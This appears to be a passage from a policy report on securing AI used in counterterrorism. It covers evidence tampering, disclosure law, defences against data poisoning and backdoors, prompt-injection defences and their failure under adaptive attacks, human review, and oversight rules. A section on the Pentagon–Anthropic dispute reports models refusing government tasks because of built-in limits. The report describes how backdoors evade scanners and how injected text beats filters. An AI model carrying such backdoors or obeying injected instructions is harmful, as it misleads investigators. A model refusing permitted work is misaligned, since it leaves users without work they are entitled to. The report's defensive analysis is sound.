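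A perfect chain of custody wouldn't have protected these defendants. If someone plants a letter on a laptop on Monday and police seize the laptop on Tuesday, a hash taken on Tuesday can only show that the files, including the planted letter, haven't changed since then. AI search tools could make this worse. A tool that searches for discussion of weapons or assassination would put such a letter at the top of its results, and it wouldn't flag that nobody had ever opened the file unless someone had designed it to check.

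### What the defence must learn, and what the state can withhold

Arsenal could find the malware only because the defence had a copy of the whole drive. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it could affect the outcome, even if only the police know about it. In England, prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. An intrusion into a system that produced important evidence should meet both tests. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 Horizon convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the system's problems.

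The law is less clear on what prosecutors must disclose about a system that produced only a lead. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case, face matching had produced a suspect and witnesses had then picked out his photograph. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the program's design and operation and the database it had searched. The court disagreed that a match is irrelevant if prosecutors don't plan to mention it at trial. The ruling doesn't bind other states or the federal courts, but its reasoning is persuasive, because a false match can lead a witness to identify the wrong person.

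Agencies will often want to keep such details secret, because describing how an intruder got in could help the next one. In US criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge replace secret material with a summary if the defendant can still defend himself about as well. If no summary would be fair and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the judge can exclude testimony or dismiss charges. England has a similar arrangement called public interest immunity. A judge can let prosecutors withhold sensitive material, but if that would make the trial unfair, they must disclose it or drop the case.

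The FBI has faced this choice over one of its own hacking tools, which it used in 2015 to identify visitors to a child abuse website called Playpen. Lawyers for one defendant, Jay Michaud, asked for the complete code so that their expert could check what the tool had done to his computer. The FBI refused, and in 2016 a federal judge in Washington state excluded the evidence the tool had produced. The next year prosecutors dropped the case to keep the code secret. Judges in many other Playpen cases didn't require the FBI to disclose the code, so a defendant's chances of getting it depend a good deal on the judge and on how specifically the defense can explain why it needs the code.

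### A corrupted face match

Suppose the shopkeeper's call about Marsh and the first messages from the human source reach the FBI in February. On March 2 the face-matching system identifies Marsh as the man photographing the barriers. On March 4 a stallholder picks Marsh's photograph from a set of six. On March 6 agents cite all four items to get a warrant, find a written plan on Marsh's laptop and arrest him. On March 20 technicians discover that an intruder has had access to the photograph database since January and has swapped the names on some records. They can't tell whether Marsh's record was one of them.

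The table shows what would probably happen to each item in a US federal court.

| Item | Connection with the match | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's call | Came before it | Unaffected |
| Source's chat messages | Came before it | Unaffected, if a witness can show that they are genuine |
| Face match | Is the doubtful output | Prosecutors leave it out |
| Stallholder's choice | Agents included Marsh's picture because of the match | Open to serious challenge |
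| Plan on the laptop | The warrant cited the match | Probably survives |

The laptop is the most important item, and lawyers would fight over it. American courts exclude the results of a search if police knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in the warrant application and the rest of the application wouldn't have justified the search. Here the agents believed the match was correct. Even without the match and the stallholder, the judge would have the shopkeeper's call and the chat messages, which may well be enough. But if the technicians had suspected an intrusion on March 5 and nobody had told the agents, the defence could argue that the FBI as a whole had been reckless.

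If the judge found the search unlawful, prosecutors could still use evidence they had obtained independently. Suppose Marsh had also emailed the plan to a friend, and agents got that email from the email company with a separate warrant that relied only on the source's reports. The jury could read that copy. In England, an unlawful search doesn't automatically rule out what police find, and the judge would mainly ask whether using the laptop would make the trial unfair.

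Marsh's lawyers could ask for the original camera image, any edits to it, and the full list of candidates with their scores. They would also want the report on the intrusion and the logs showing who changed which records. Some of those logs may belong to the vendor, and prosecutors' duty to disclose doesn't necessarily cover a private company's files, so the defence might need a court order. The most useful request would be to run the image again on a copy of the database from before January. If Marsh came first again, the tampering probably hadn't caused the match. If he disappeared from the list, his lawyers would have a strong argument that the stallholder had picked a man the software should never have suggested.

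### Has a court excluded evidence because someone attacked an AI system?

No court is publicly known to have rejected AI evidence because the system was compromised, in a terrorism case or any other. Courts have rejected AI evidence for other reasons, even when nobody had attacked the software. In March 2024, a judge in Washington state barred a video that the defence in a murder case had sharpened with AI, because forensic video analysts didn't accept the method as reliable.

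The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that attacks haven't affected any trials. No attack on an agency's AI model is publicly known, so a defendant would rarely have grounds to allege one. Prosecutors who discovered an attack could also rely on other evidence or drop the charges, as they did in Texas after the informant fabricated recordings, and then no judge would have to rule on the attack.

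## Which protections work, and how well?

The protections with the best record are limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as rules about which files a user can open and which actions an AI agent can take. Tools for detecting poisoned data, backdoors or injected instructions catch many known attacks but often fail once an attacker adapts to them. Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratory tests, and nobody has published a test on a working counterterrorism system.

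### Signed data and screening

The main official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies recommend strict tracking of where data come from and how they change. The original data get a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone who later changes the data signs the change. Every change goes into a ledger that accepts new entries but no edits. If the database fails a check before a training run, staff stop the run and look for the alteration.

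Digitally signing records would catch an intruder who uses a stolen password to edit old tips but doesn't have the signing key. It wouldn't stop a contractor who labels threatening posts as harmless, because he signs his labels with his own valid key. But once someone notices a few bad labels, the signatures show who made them and which others to check. A signature added today to an older, unsigned record in CopLink X can prove only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed.

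The NSA and its partners also recommend anomaly detection, which removes odd-looking data before training. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes one such filter for voice-command recordings, which removed more than 98% of the poisoned ones in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean ones. Yet a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough for the attack to succeed, and in one test the filter removed 99% of the poisoned recordings but still left 54.

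Filters did much worse in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), which tested attacks on software that learns to recognise malware. With no defence, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time. Six defences lowered the success rate only to 89–93% when the training labels came from one particular antivirus product. The poisoned files were working programs that closely resembled normal ones, so the filters had little to detect. Ordinary-looking tips written by an attacker would be hard to filter for the same reason.

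Some filters compare new data with a small set that staff have already checked. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier research in which five such filters failed when less than 1% of the checked set was poisoned. One of them did worse than choosing at random when there was a single poisoned image among 100. An agency would have to guard its checked set more closely than anything else in the collection. Filters also tend to discard a lot of good data, and in a collection of tips they would probably discard the unusual ones first, including some about real threats.

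Later experiments cast doubt on the official advice from the NSA and its partners to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. Those by Souly and colleagues suggest that this hardly helps, and those by Clarke and colleagues suggest that it can even backfire.

### Robust training and differential privacy

Robust training limits the harm from bad data that get through. One method divides the training data into five parts, trains a separate model on each and has the five models vote. A single poisoned example can affect only one vote. Fifty examples scattered at random would probably reach all five models, and the method would then guarantee nothing. It may still help, because each model would train on only about ten of them, and Bowers and colleagues needed about 32 to corrupt their filter. To get that many into each part, an attacker might have to plant about 160. The drawback is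 that each model learns from only a fifth of the data. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a five-part version cut the attack's success against one detector to 77%, which is better than the filters achieved but still not safe.

Differential privacy addresses a different problem, which is a thief who tests whether a certain person's file was in the training data. During training, the program limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise. The resulting guarantee is

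Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in only one record, M is the training process, and S is any group of models it might produce. The privacy budget is ε, with lower values giving more privacy, and δ is a small number that allows for rare exceptions. The formula means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if that one record had been different.

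If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a given person's file was in the data by at most e^ε. In Marsh's cell of ten with one informant, each member's odds start at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. With ε = 1, they can rise to 2.7 to 9, or 23%. With ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 9, or 99.7%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. Real attacks usually fall far short of that limit, though.

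The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a source appears in ten reports and each has a privacy budget of 1, the total budget for that person is 10. To protect the source across all ten, an agency would have to treat everything about that person as a single record, which means adding more noise.

The NSA and its partners say that differential privacy reduces accuracy but give no figures. In 2022, De and colleagues at DeepMind trained an image classifier with ε = 8 and reached 81% on a standard test where ordinary training exceeds 95%. They did much better when they started from a model already trained on other images. On a harder test, this approach came within about four percentage points of the best model trained without differential privacy. That is encouraging for an agency that fine-tunes an existing model. But tips about terrorism are rare, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues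 found in 2019 that accuracy falls most for kinds of data with few examples.

It is safer to leave the identities of human sources out of the training data. The NSA and its partners recommend masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic invented ones. A model can't reveal a name it was never given, but if only the name is masked, it might still reveal that an informant is Marsh's brother-in-law. Removing every revealing detail could leave the reports too vague to be useful for training.

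### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

An agency that buys a model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on, so it has to examine the model itself for hidden behaviour. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on this for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but worked less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but needs much more computing power.

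In one round of testing on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly distinguished clean models from those with backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. An attacker with many posts to hide might accept a backdoor that works only half the time.

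Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors, for example if a model has learned to associate grass with cows. These weaknesses often caused false alarms in detectors. Nobody in the programme found a way to remove a backdoor completely without risking damage to the rest of the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that corrupted them. The scanner gets the model to repeat parts of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour in a way that suggests a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so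 few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner needs the model's files, so the FBI couldn't run it on a language model that stays on a cloud provider's machines. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Other researchers have described backdoors that escape it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a certain kind of enthusiasm about Harry Potter set off the backdoor, and only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the subject. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes a backdoor that is partly in the computer's hardware, so even a perfect scan of the model's files would miss it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and a different scanner, which looks for suspicious outputs, found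 nothing wrong.

False alarms are common in other tests. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that flagged two of six clean models only because their training settings differed. With a correction, the method avoided both false alarms and caught every backdoored model.

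A backdoor designed to evade a detector can have other weaknesses. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), the attacker poisoned a model that judges whether text is positive, and chose "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger because the words already sounded positive. The detector missed the backdoor, but other positive words also set it off, and a simple filter on incoming text found and removed the trigger words. A scan is worth running on any downloaded model, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

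### Permissions that the model can't override

In a secure retrieval system, the database checks what an analyst may see before it passes any text to the language model. Giving the model everything and telling it what to keep secret is risky. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, learning from each failure over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they held.

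The only defence that prevented leaks was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works best when the exact text to block can be specified in advance. It can block an informant's name but would probably miss a description such as "the barber who joined the chat in March". Permissions at the retrieval stage are stronger, because the model can't reveal a passage it never received.

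Access controls still depend on correct settings, as the FBI's mistake with Virgil Griffith's messages showed. They can also slow an investigation. The NSA and its partners say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. Under that rule, a summary that uses one secret file would also be secret, and an agent without clearance couldn't read any of it, even the parts that came from a newspaper.

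An agency can disconnect the network that holds its most sensitive files from the internet. This shuts out most remote intruders, but it also prevents the agency from using cloud-based models on that network. People still have to carry data onto the network, including every new tip and the contents of every seized phone. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that an infected flash drive had spread malicious software through the military's classified network in 2008.

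### The price of splitting data

Compartments, which are separate stores with separate permissions, limit how much a thief can read with one stolen password. Suppose an agency spreads its records at random over ten equal compartments. A thief who gets into one sees 10% of the records. But two records about the same plot also have only a 10% chance of being in the same compartment, so an analyst with access to one compartment at a time would miss 90% of such links. Real agencies divide files by case, which keeps related records together only if someone already knows they are related.

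People who argue against compartments usually cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who became one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but it didn't put him on a watchlist until August 2001. When the FBI began looking for him that month, an agent in New York who was investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing asked to help. An FBI analyst told him he couldn't, because the information came from intelligence and he worked on criminal cases. He replied angrily that someday someone would die because of such rules. The 9/11 Commission concluded that agencies should replace the habit of "need to know" with a "need to share".

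Defenders of compartments can cite the 2010 leak of State Department cables. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables from a military network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department had made them available on that network as part of the push to share more information, and it cut off the network's access after the leak.

Sharing information didn't always lead analysts to connect it, either. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, although his father had warned a US embassy about him. A White House review found that analysts had access to the relevant information but hadn't put it together. Even in the Mihdhar case, the barrier to sharing was partly a misunderstanding. The Commission found that everyone involved was confused about the rules, and that the New York agent could have joined the search.

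Both sides are partly right. The Detroit case is the best argument for AI that connects records, because people had access to the clues but missed them. But such a tool needs the same kind of combined data that made Manning's leak so large.

One middle option is a hit/no-hit search, which tells the searcher only that a matching record exists. Europol lets Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, search some of its data this way. A hit alone could still tip off Marsh if he had a stolen login. The agency can avoid this by notifying only the officer who owns the file, who then decides whether to contact the searcher. This adds hours or days, and the matching system still has to read every record, which makes it the most attractive target. Even so, one matching system that few people can log into is easier to guard than every analyst's account.

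### Reading hostile documents

Agencies should assume that a seized phone contains an attack. If examiners copy each phone on a separate computer and wipe that computer afterwards, a malicious file of the kind Marlinspike described can damage only that phone's report. This requires extra equipment and causes some delay.

A language model also needs protection from the text it reads. One approach is to help it recognise injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers broke through twelve defences by adapting to each one. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Of four filters that scan text for injections, three let through more than 90% of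 the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they tried. Many winning texts read like routine office procedures, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked harmless documents. The researchers still think filters are useful against careless attackers.

Defences also did worse against adaptive attacks in other tests, but the size of the drop varied. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptation raised the success rate of the best attacks on one small model from 22% to 42%, averaged over the defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences more than half the time.

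The other approach limits what the model can do once it has been fooled. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares systems in which ordinary software checks every action against fixed rules. Many of these systems follow a principle from the 1970s, that a program which has read untrusted data can't authorise a trusted action. A model that had read Marsh's phone could write a summary but couldn't close a tip or send an email.

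One of these systems, CaMeL, allowed no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop. It completed 77% of the test tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected model, and processed nearly three times as much text. That trade-off seems reasonable for an agency whose models read hostile material every day.

These systems have faced far fewer adaptive attacks than the filters have. Narisetty and colleagues tested one called Progent, which had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The result is promising but limited, because they used a small, weak model and a single type of handwritten attack. The rules also depend on correctly identifying untrusted data. If an investigator pastes a suspect's message into his own request, the software may treat it as the investigator's words.

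The most serious gap is that the rules cover actions but not accuracy, so Marsh's note could still make the summary misleading. Agents need to check the summary without relying on the model, such as by running a keyword search of all 60,000 messages or reading a random few hundred. A second AI summary of the same phone isn't independent confirmation, because the same note may distort it too. Agents also need independent confirmation before they act on a face match or a record.

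### Does human review catch the model's mistakes?

Agencies often say that a person checks the AI's output. These checks catch some mistakes but miss others. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published a study of London police trials of live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray could assess 42 of the system's matches. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible. They then stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person.

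People make more mistakes when an AI is confidently wrong, as it would appear to be if someone tampered with its scores. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately false. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct and about 20% of the time when it was false. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%. Reviewing tips differs from reading mammograms, but both require people to judge unclear material quickly with a suggestion already on the screen.

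Suppose a poisoned triage model gives low scores to 100 real threats. Reviewers who would recognise 80% of them unaided would find 80 if the scores didn't influence them. If the scores influenced them as much as the false ratings influenced the least experienced radiologists, they would find 20. If nobody opened low-scoring tips, they would find none.

Hiding a tip's score until the reviewer has decided should help, but the tip's position in the queue still reveals the score. An agency could mix some randomly chosen low-scoring tips into the top of the queue without marking them. If one tip in 20 were added this way, reviewers would spend 5% of their time on these tips, and urgent tips would wait slightly longer.

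An agency could test its reviewers by planting invented threats with falsely low scores and counting how many they catch. Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that occasionally adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag. Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test analysts with AI output that is plausible but unreliable. Until an agency has run such a test, it doesn't know whether its reviewers are a safeguard. Recording how often reviewers overrule the score would also help, although a low number could mean either that the model is very good or that the reviewers aren't really checking.

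### Getting back to a trustworthy system

Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logs among the basic protections for AI systems. A common way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new log entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is the function that calculates the new hash. If an intruder alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole machine could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest hash to a separate computer every few minutes. The recalculated chain then won't match the hashes saved there. This takes very few resources, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

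Versioned data can be repaired after tampering. The NSA and its partners recommend storing each lasting change to training data as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. An agency that did the same with its records could undo every change made through one stolen account since January and keep everyone else's work. If it had only a full backup from January, it would have to choose between keeping the tampered records and losing months of work.

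Deciding how long to keep old versions is harder. In the Bhima Koregaon case, the attacker controlled Rona Wilson's laptop for 22 months. An agency that deletes old versions after 90 days would have no clean copy to restore after an intrusion that long. But each extra year of old versions gives a thief more to steal and keeps personal details that the agency may have had good reason to delete.

Tips keep arriving while staff repair the system. Reviewing 4,300 tips a day at ten minutes each would take about 717 hours, or 90 people working eight-hour shifts. An agency that has relied on AI summaries and scores for years may no longer have that many people who know how to review tips without them. When hackers disrupted Baltimore's emergency dispatch system in March 2018, staff had to pass on call details by hand instead of through software for about 17 hours, with no time to learn how.

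Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume some poisoning will happen and to plan how to work when they can't trust their AI. For a tip line, that could mean switching off the scores for a few hours each month, with extra staff on duty in case urgent tips wait too long. These drills would also give the FBI the speed comparison it has never published.

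## Who checks that agencies have secured their AI?

Agencies mostly check their own AI. Auditors, regulators and legislators have some power to inspect the systems, but the newer AI rules deal largely with accuracy and fairness, and lawmakers wrote the older security rules for databases and networks. Intelligence work is often entirely exempt from the AI rules. No outside body has published a test of whether a counterterrorism agency's AI can withstand an attack.

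### The White House rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies 365 days to apply basic safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The term broadly covers tools whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must stop using tools that don't comply. Biometric Update explains that an agency must also test a vendor's product when it can't see the code, the model or the data, for instance by sending the product systematic queries.

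According to the January 2026 inventory, the FBI had not completed the requirements for any of its nine deployed high-impact uses. It had until April 3, but the Justice Department missed that deadline too, and in August it still hadn't posted an updated inventory, according to FedScoop. It isn't public whether the bureau has since finished the work, obtained waivers (which the memorandum allows) or switched anything off.

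The FBI may have done more testing than its paperwork shows. Katie Noyes, its chief AI officer, told a conference in August that an internal review board handles testing of each use in various environments, and that some uses go "back to the drawing board". This review is a real check if the board often rejects tools, but the bureau hasn't published the board's results.

Full compliance with the memorandum would not guarantee that an agency's AI is secure. For example, a face-matching program can pass an accuracy test on ordinary photographs but fail when a man holds a specially made pattern near his mouth. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI in national security systems, which include systems used for intelligence activities, so it probably doesn't apply to some of the FBI's counterterrorism tools.

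### The older security rules

Federal information-security law covers AI tools as it does other software. Each agency must protect its systems, and its inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security programme every year. The law counts any unauthorised threat to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability as an incident, so poisoning a triage model would qualify. But the evaluations mostly check whether staff do things like fix known flaws and control who can log in, and an agency could do all of that well while running a model that arrived with a backdoor.

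An agency must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has happened. In the breach of the FBI's surveillance network, officials reached that conclusion on March 23, 2026, 34 days after the bureau began investigating. It can take weeks to learn what an intruder reached, so the delay may have been justified. The duty is least useful against silent corruption, because an agency can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

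The FBI also sets a security policy for criminal-justice data, which applies to every police force and contractor that handles records from systems such as the national crime database, including AI suppliers. The policy requires encryption, background checks and a second login step, and FBI auditors review each state's lead agency at least every three years. An auditor can confirm that an AI supplier encrypts the records but still not know whether its model can be fooled.

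### What the inspector general found

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the closest thing to an outside review of the FBI's AI. Congress ordered it under a 2022 law meant to speed up the intelligence agencies' use of AI, so the auditors examined whether the FBI was adopting AI both quickly enough and responsibly. They interviewed officials and read policies, but didn't try to break into or deceive any of the tools.

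The auditors checked the FBI's compliance with 15 provisions of the law. The bureau had completed three, and ten others depended on action by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI was also 15 months late with a report to Congress on its AI work, which had been due in June 2023.

The auditors did find that the FBI has a reasonable structure for approving AI tools. A team that wants to use one fills in a form about the tool's purpose, its risks and plans for monitoring it. An AI Ethics Council, which the FBI set up in 2021, then decides by majority vote. If the team can't meet the council's requirements, it has to revise its plan or retire the tool. The FBI published its overall AI policy only in October 2024, too late for the auditors to assess it fully.

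The council can vote only on tools it knows about, and suppliers can embed AI without telling the FBI. Staff told the auditors that only a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, would reveal embedded AI for certain, and few suppliers provide one. An FBI official was also concerned that vendors don't have to have their embedded AI models independently tested. Face recognition is a partial exception, because NIST tests some of those products.

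Oversight would still have gaps even with better access. *Challenge 4*, a 2024 overview of the Justice Department's technology problems by its Office of the Inspector General, warns of "a lack of robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. It also notes that two recommendations from a 2022 audit of the FBI's supply-chain security were still open two years later. The FBI has approved many more AI uses since then, and no follow-up audit of that growth is public.

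### The European Union's delayed duty

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American rules by naming specific attacks. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, including data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models, inputs crafted to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. Police tools that profile suspects or assess the reliability of evidence are generally high-risk, as are systems that identify people by their faces at a distance.

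The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments passed that year delayed it for these tools until December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already have by then generally don't have to comply until August 2030. Once the duty applies, suppliers of most police tools will assess their own compliance, and a regulator will be able to check it later.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments insisted on this, and the EU's treaties leave national security to them. But terrorism cases routinely cross the line between national security and policing. If Marsh lived in Europe, an intelligence service might use an exempt tool to find his chat group and pass his name to the police, who would then search his phone with a tool the Act covers. Someone who had corrupted the exempt tool could mislead the whole inquiry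 without touching anything the regulator is allowed to inspect.

### The British exemptions

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Privacy International found that the country's intelligence agencies can get exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It also found serious gaps in how the main surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, covers AI. The group concluded that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences" and wants Parliament to ban some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

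The most important exemption for security is that, where national security requires it, the intelligence agencies don't have to report a data breach to the Information Commissioner, the regulator they would normally tell. The Data Protection Act 2018 still requires them to take security measures suited to the risk.

The government usually answers such criticism by saying that the agencies already face strict oversight. Judges have to approve the most intrusive warrants, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies, a committee of Parliament examines their work and a tribunal hears complaints. These bodies can see secret material, so "few guardrails" is too strong if it means that nobody can look. But they mostly check whether an agency had the right to collect and use someone's data. None of them has said publicly that it routinely tests whether an outsider has tampered with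 the model that analyses the data.

*UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training*, a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes how the agencies lobbied to relax "burdensome" limits on training AI with large sets of personal data. In 2024, Parliament loosened the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The dispute was mainly about privacy, but it also matters for security because such data are often public, which makes them easier to poison.

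### When the supplier is the risk

Agencies also depend on companies that decide, before delivery, how a model will behave. In 2026, two American courts disagreed on whether that influence makes a supplier a security risk.

The dispute was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models US intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and within days the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case.

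The first final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), went largely in Anthropic's favour. A Pentagon memo had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't, and the government didn't rebut it. Once a Claude model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't see users' questions, change the model or shut it down. Updating Claude requires replacing the whole model, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before using it.

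The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version of Claude. The judge replied that many defence suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason was the Pentagon's distrust of a company that had criticised it in public. The judge ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment.

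On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority was less concerned with secret sabotage than with restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The Pentagon was also unsure that Claude would perform as needed after a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. It also held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026).

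Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws:

| | California ruling, August | Washington ruling, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main question | Is there reason to expect covert sabotage? | Could built-in limits stop the model from working as needed? |
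| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Each court could be right about the statute it considered, but they contradict each other about the Pentagon's motive. One court saw punishment for criticism, and the other saw an ordinary dispute over terms.

The appeals court's worry about refusals is valid for counterterrorism. A model trained not to discuss explosives might refuse to translate a bomb-making manual from Marsh's laptop. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, encountered refusals because it was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. An agency can find many of these problems in advance by testing a model on realistic material.

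A hidden backdoor is much harder to find, and research on backdoor scanners suggests that the Pentagon's tests could miss one. The government's fallback argument was therefore technically sound, but it applies to every supplier of a large model, so an agency that excludes one company has the same problem with the next company's model. At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges called such AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

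The president's order also showed how quickly an agency can lose a tool without an attack. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Claude, the State Department had told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and Homeland Security leaders had ordered firewall blocks. If an agency had relied on Claude alone to summarize tips, the summaries would have stopped. The FBI reduces this risk by building tools that can switch between models, although each new model needs its own security tests.

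Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The request was still pending on November 20, and the September ruling stands until the full court acts. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

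### How much should agencies publish?

Agencies have a good reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. If the FBI announced that its triage model underrated threats written in a certain language, Marsh's group could switch to that language the same day. With ordinary software, researchers often give the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That custom works less well for AI, because retraining a model can take a long time and prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

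Critics reply that secrecy also hides neglect. Those cited by Biometric Update want the Justice Department to disclose what data was used to train each tool, how often it makes mistakes in the conditions in which the FBI uses it, and how the bureau detects a decline in the tool's performance. The department responds that it reviews its inventory rigorously and withholds information under standards similar to those in freedom of information law.

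Some of the information critics want would help an attacker, especially a breakdown of the mistakes a tool makes, but knowing that the FBI missed a testing deadline would help very little. Some observers say that the Department of Homeland Security, which also has many secrets, discloses more about its AI than the Justice Department does. If so, the Justice Department could probably disclose more without much danger.

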